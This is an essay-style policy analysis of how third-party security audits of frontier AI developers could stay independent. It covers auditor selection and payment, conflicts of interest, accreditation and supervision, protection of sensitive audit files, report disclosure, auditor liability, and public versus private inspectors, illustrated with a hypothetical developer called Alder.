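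Developers can also influence who works on an assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A developer has a good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could use that power to keep out the most persistent investigators.

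### Could somebody else choose and pay?

A regulator could assign the auditor. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Public vs Private Bodies* that each audit go to a firm with the right expertise, chosen from a pool. Alder could then no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. It should still be able to object, for example to a firm that had leaked another client's documents, but the regulator would decide whether the objection was justified.

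The shortage of auditors limits this remedy. If only four firms are qualified, and one advises Alder on security and another works for its closest rival, the regulator has two left to choose from. An assigned firm may also spend its first month learning how the company works, which a long-serving auditor would already know.

Assigning auditors to developers works better if the developers don't pay them directly. If ten developers each paid $1.2 million a year into a fund that the regulator controls, the regulator could buy ten audits at $1 million each and spend the remaining $2 million repeating parts of them to check the auditors' work. The auditors would then want to please the regulator, which is usually an improvement, although a regulator that had publicly praised a developer might not welcome bad news about it.

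An insurer could pay the auditor instead. It loses money if a lenient auditor leads it to underestimate the risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. But if Alder's policy pays at most $50 million and a theft would cost other people $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $950 million. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

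They recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want the industry to make progress in moving away from having developers pay auditors directly by the end of 2026. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

### Jobs, shares and other business

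A cooling-off period stops people from moving directly between a developer and its auditor. An engineer who built Alder's approval software in 2027 shouldn't judge it in 2028. Auditors might also go easy on former colleagues, or on a company they hope to join. But that engineer may know the software's weak points better than anyone, and a long ban would exclude many of the few people with experience of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit.

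Former employees often own shares in the developer, and if the company is private, they may be unable to sell them quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Disclosure alone could be too weak a safeguard for a senior technical specialist whose savings depend on the developer's next funding round.

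Limits on revenue from any one client address the auditing firm's own financial dependence. In other fields, the limit is often 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each and exceed both limits. A firm that charges Alder $1 million would need a total income of at least $10 million to stay within the 10% limit. Large accounting and security firms could meet it easily, but a small specialist might need a higher limit or other kinds of client.

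A firm-wide limit can also fail to protect the independence of the partner who signs the report. Alder's $1 million might be a tiny fraction of a global accounting firm's income, but Alder might account for most of that partner's work. The firm should therefore not base the partner's pay or promotion on keeping Alder as a client.

Disclosing ties is the easiest remedy to adopt. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. A reader who knows about Accenture's other business with Anthropic can take it into account. But the reader still can't tell how much the tie affected the result, and Accenture would have the same incentive whether or not anyone knew about it. A rule against selling other services to an audit client would remove that incentive, but it would also exclude some of the largest firms.

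### Accreditation and a supervisor for the auditors

Accreditation checks whether an auditor is fit to do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, the first covering AI systems, auditing methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as information security or biosecurity, and organisations could qualify partly through their accredited staff. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would give university researchers experience and increase the supply of auditors.

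Somebody has to inspect finished audits, because an exam can't show whether an auditor looked carefully at Alder. The United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. It would inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. As a private body, it could offer higher salaries than a government agency.

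The supervisor can check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Suppose Alder's auditor examined 59 grants of access to the weights and found no problem, but the second auditor finds four improper grants in the same sample. The supervisor would have good reason to question the rest of the report. Repeating every audit would nearly double the cost, so the supervisor could repeat only a few, without announcing in advance which ones.

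Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under government supervision. An AI version would supervise developers directly, whereas a PCAOB-style body would supervise their auditors. If it had only five members paying equal fees, each developer would provide a fifth of the budget, and a threat to withhold money or cooperation could put great pressure on the body. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the board of their proposed body and fund it from several sources.

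Khan says developers could also gain influence by giving technical advice. A body that keeps updating its standards will need that advice, and the developers know the most. She argues that an agency with power over binding rules should consult the public and give reasons for each change. This would take time, but it would make it harder for a developer to weaken a requirement in a private meeting.

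A PCAOB for AI wouldn't end auditors' conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing has continued to struggle with them since the reforms that created the PCAOB. An AI version might also have only four or five audit firms to supervise. A small unit inside the regulator could do the same job if it could afford to hire people who understand the work.

### The auditor's file as a target

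The auditor's file on Alder would record the unlimited backup connection, the alarm that nobody answers at weekends and the names of the people who can approve access. A thief might find it easier to steal this file from the auditor than to discover the weaknesses at Alder. The precautions against such theft also make the audit less reliable, so the auditor and the company need to agree on them before work begins.

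The company can require auditors to read sensitive documents in a reading room at its own offices, on computers it supplies. During METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, each researcher had an escort on site and used devices that never left the premises, according to CNA. This keeps the documents off the auditors' own laptops, which are less secure. But the company might be able to see what auditors search for, and could clean up a problem before they reached it. Auditors should therefore have their own locked storage and a written assurance that the company won't monitor their searches.

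**Limits on copying.** If auditors can take away only handwritten notes, a thief would learn less than from a stolen network diagram. But the auditors are also more likely to make mistakes, and they can't compare this year's diagram with last year's. A supervisor who later inspects the audit may have nothing to examine. Alder could keep the evidence in sealed storage while the auditor keeps only its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The supervisor could then visit Alder and use the fingerprint to check that the evidence hasn't changed.

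An audit firm can split its auditors into teams that each see a different part of the company, so that no single spy or stolen account reveals everything. At Alder, this could hide the most serious finding, which came from putting the backup connection and the ignored alarm together. At least one trusted person therefore has to see all the teams' findings. A firm that audits several developers also needs to keep the teams for different clients apart. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar with "clean teams", whose members stay out of decisions in which the other side's secrets would be useful.

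Redaction does the most damage when it happens before the auditor sees the documents, because the auditor can't judge what is missing. If Alder blacked out the building names in its list of network connections, the auditor couldn't match the list to the cables. Redacting the published report does less harm, since the auditor has seen the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. Mother Jones reports that the AI agents' analysis in the Hugging Face investigation often missed key details. An auditor who relied on such a summary would therefore need to check at least a random sample of the originals.

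### Who should read the report?

Alder's board and senior executives need the full report because they have to pay for repairs and decide what to fix first. The regulator also has a strong claim to see everything when the law requires the audit. Illinois law doesn't guarantee this, since it lets developers redact the copy they send to officials. For the transparency reports in OpenAI's proposal, Khan recommends that developers file a confidential unredacted version with a regulator and that somebody have the power to settle disputes over redactions. The same arrangement would suit audit reports.

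If the regulator keeps a full copy of the audit report, a spy could steal it from there. Officials could instead read the most sensitive pages at the company, as the auditors do, and keep a shorter version that identifies each failure and the deadline for fixing it.

Business customers need less detail than the regulator but more than a press release. A bank that sends its clients' documents to Alder would want to know whether the audit covered the servers that store them. It could read a longer summary under a confidentiality agreement, as customers do with SOC 2 reports. The summary should leave out anything that would help an attacker, because a foreign intelligence service can set up a company and become a customer.

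If the public gets only a summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to state that it is fair. In the monitoring review, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo Research negotiated better terms for its current work. Those terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

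Publishing audit failures gives a company a reason to avoid them and lets customers choose a safer competitor. Other developers can also check their own systems for the same weakness. But a report that Alder failed to meet SL3 could encourage criminals to attack the company, even without technical detail. Fear of bad publicity may also make companies hide evidence from auditors and make auditors soften their language.

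Delaying publication would reduce the first danger. The regulator could let Alder keep a serious failure secret for up to 90 days while it made repairs, then publish what kind of control had failed and how long the repair took. Without a deadline, a company might take years to fix everything. If Alder missed the deadline, the regulator could publish that a serious weakness remained without saying where. That carries some risk, but customers would otherwise keep trusting a company that the regulator knew to be unsafe.

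### Who could sue the auditor?

Alder could sue an auditor for driving away its customers with an unfair report, and victims of a theft could sue the auditor for hiding the danger with a careless one. If an auditor earned $1 million a year in fees and a court awarded the victims $1 billion, the award would equal a thousand years of fees. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which need an audit most.

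They propose a legal "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. An auditor who honestly reports the backup connection shouldn't have to pay damages if the report lowers Alder's share price. The protection should end if the auditor misuses confidential information or ignores professional standards. Developers could make similar promises in their contracts before any law exists, including a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who test their systems under agreed rules.

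Complete immunity would remove one of the few reasons an auditor has to be strict. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither developer nor auditor is liable. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A narrower law could let victims sue a negligent auditor but cap the damages at, say, ten times the annual fee. Alder's auditor would then risk $10 million, which is enough to encourage strictness but small enough to insure. The developer would remain liable for damages above the cap.

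### Public inspectors or private firms?

Khan questions the assumption in OpenAI's proposal that the country should build a private industry of assessors from scratch. She argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier developers. Five companies also can't give steady work to ten competing specialist firms, so the competition that is supposed to keep private auditors honest may never develop.

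Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that private auditing avoids concentrating too much power over AI in one institution. An administration that controlled every audit could use a bad report to punish a developer it disliked. A shortage of staff can seriously weaken even a well-designed public scheme. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal for government tests before release, a developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time, so the requirement would have little effect if CAISI had too few staff.

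Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear plants' computer systems and company accounts. Government bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the industry. The study describes how governments have divided the work but doesn't measure which division produces better audits.

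Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical model tests. They think private firms under public oversight could do security audits more efficiently, because other industries already have such audits. Their argument is convincing for checks of passwords, access records and door locks, but a test of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal model weights meets all four of their conditions for government involvement. They estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of employees for AI audits of all kinds, a figure they call a rough first approximation.

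The work could be divided in the same way. A private firm would examine Alder's ordinary controls every year, and a smaller government team with security clearances would read the full report and test the defences against state attackers. More people would see Alder's secrets, and the two teams would have to agree on who checks what. But if a later administration cut the government team, as the United States has recently done with security inspections at nuclear plants, Alder would still have an auditor.
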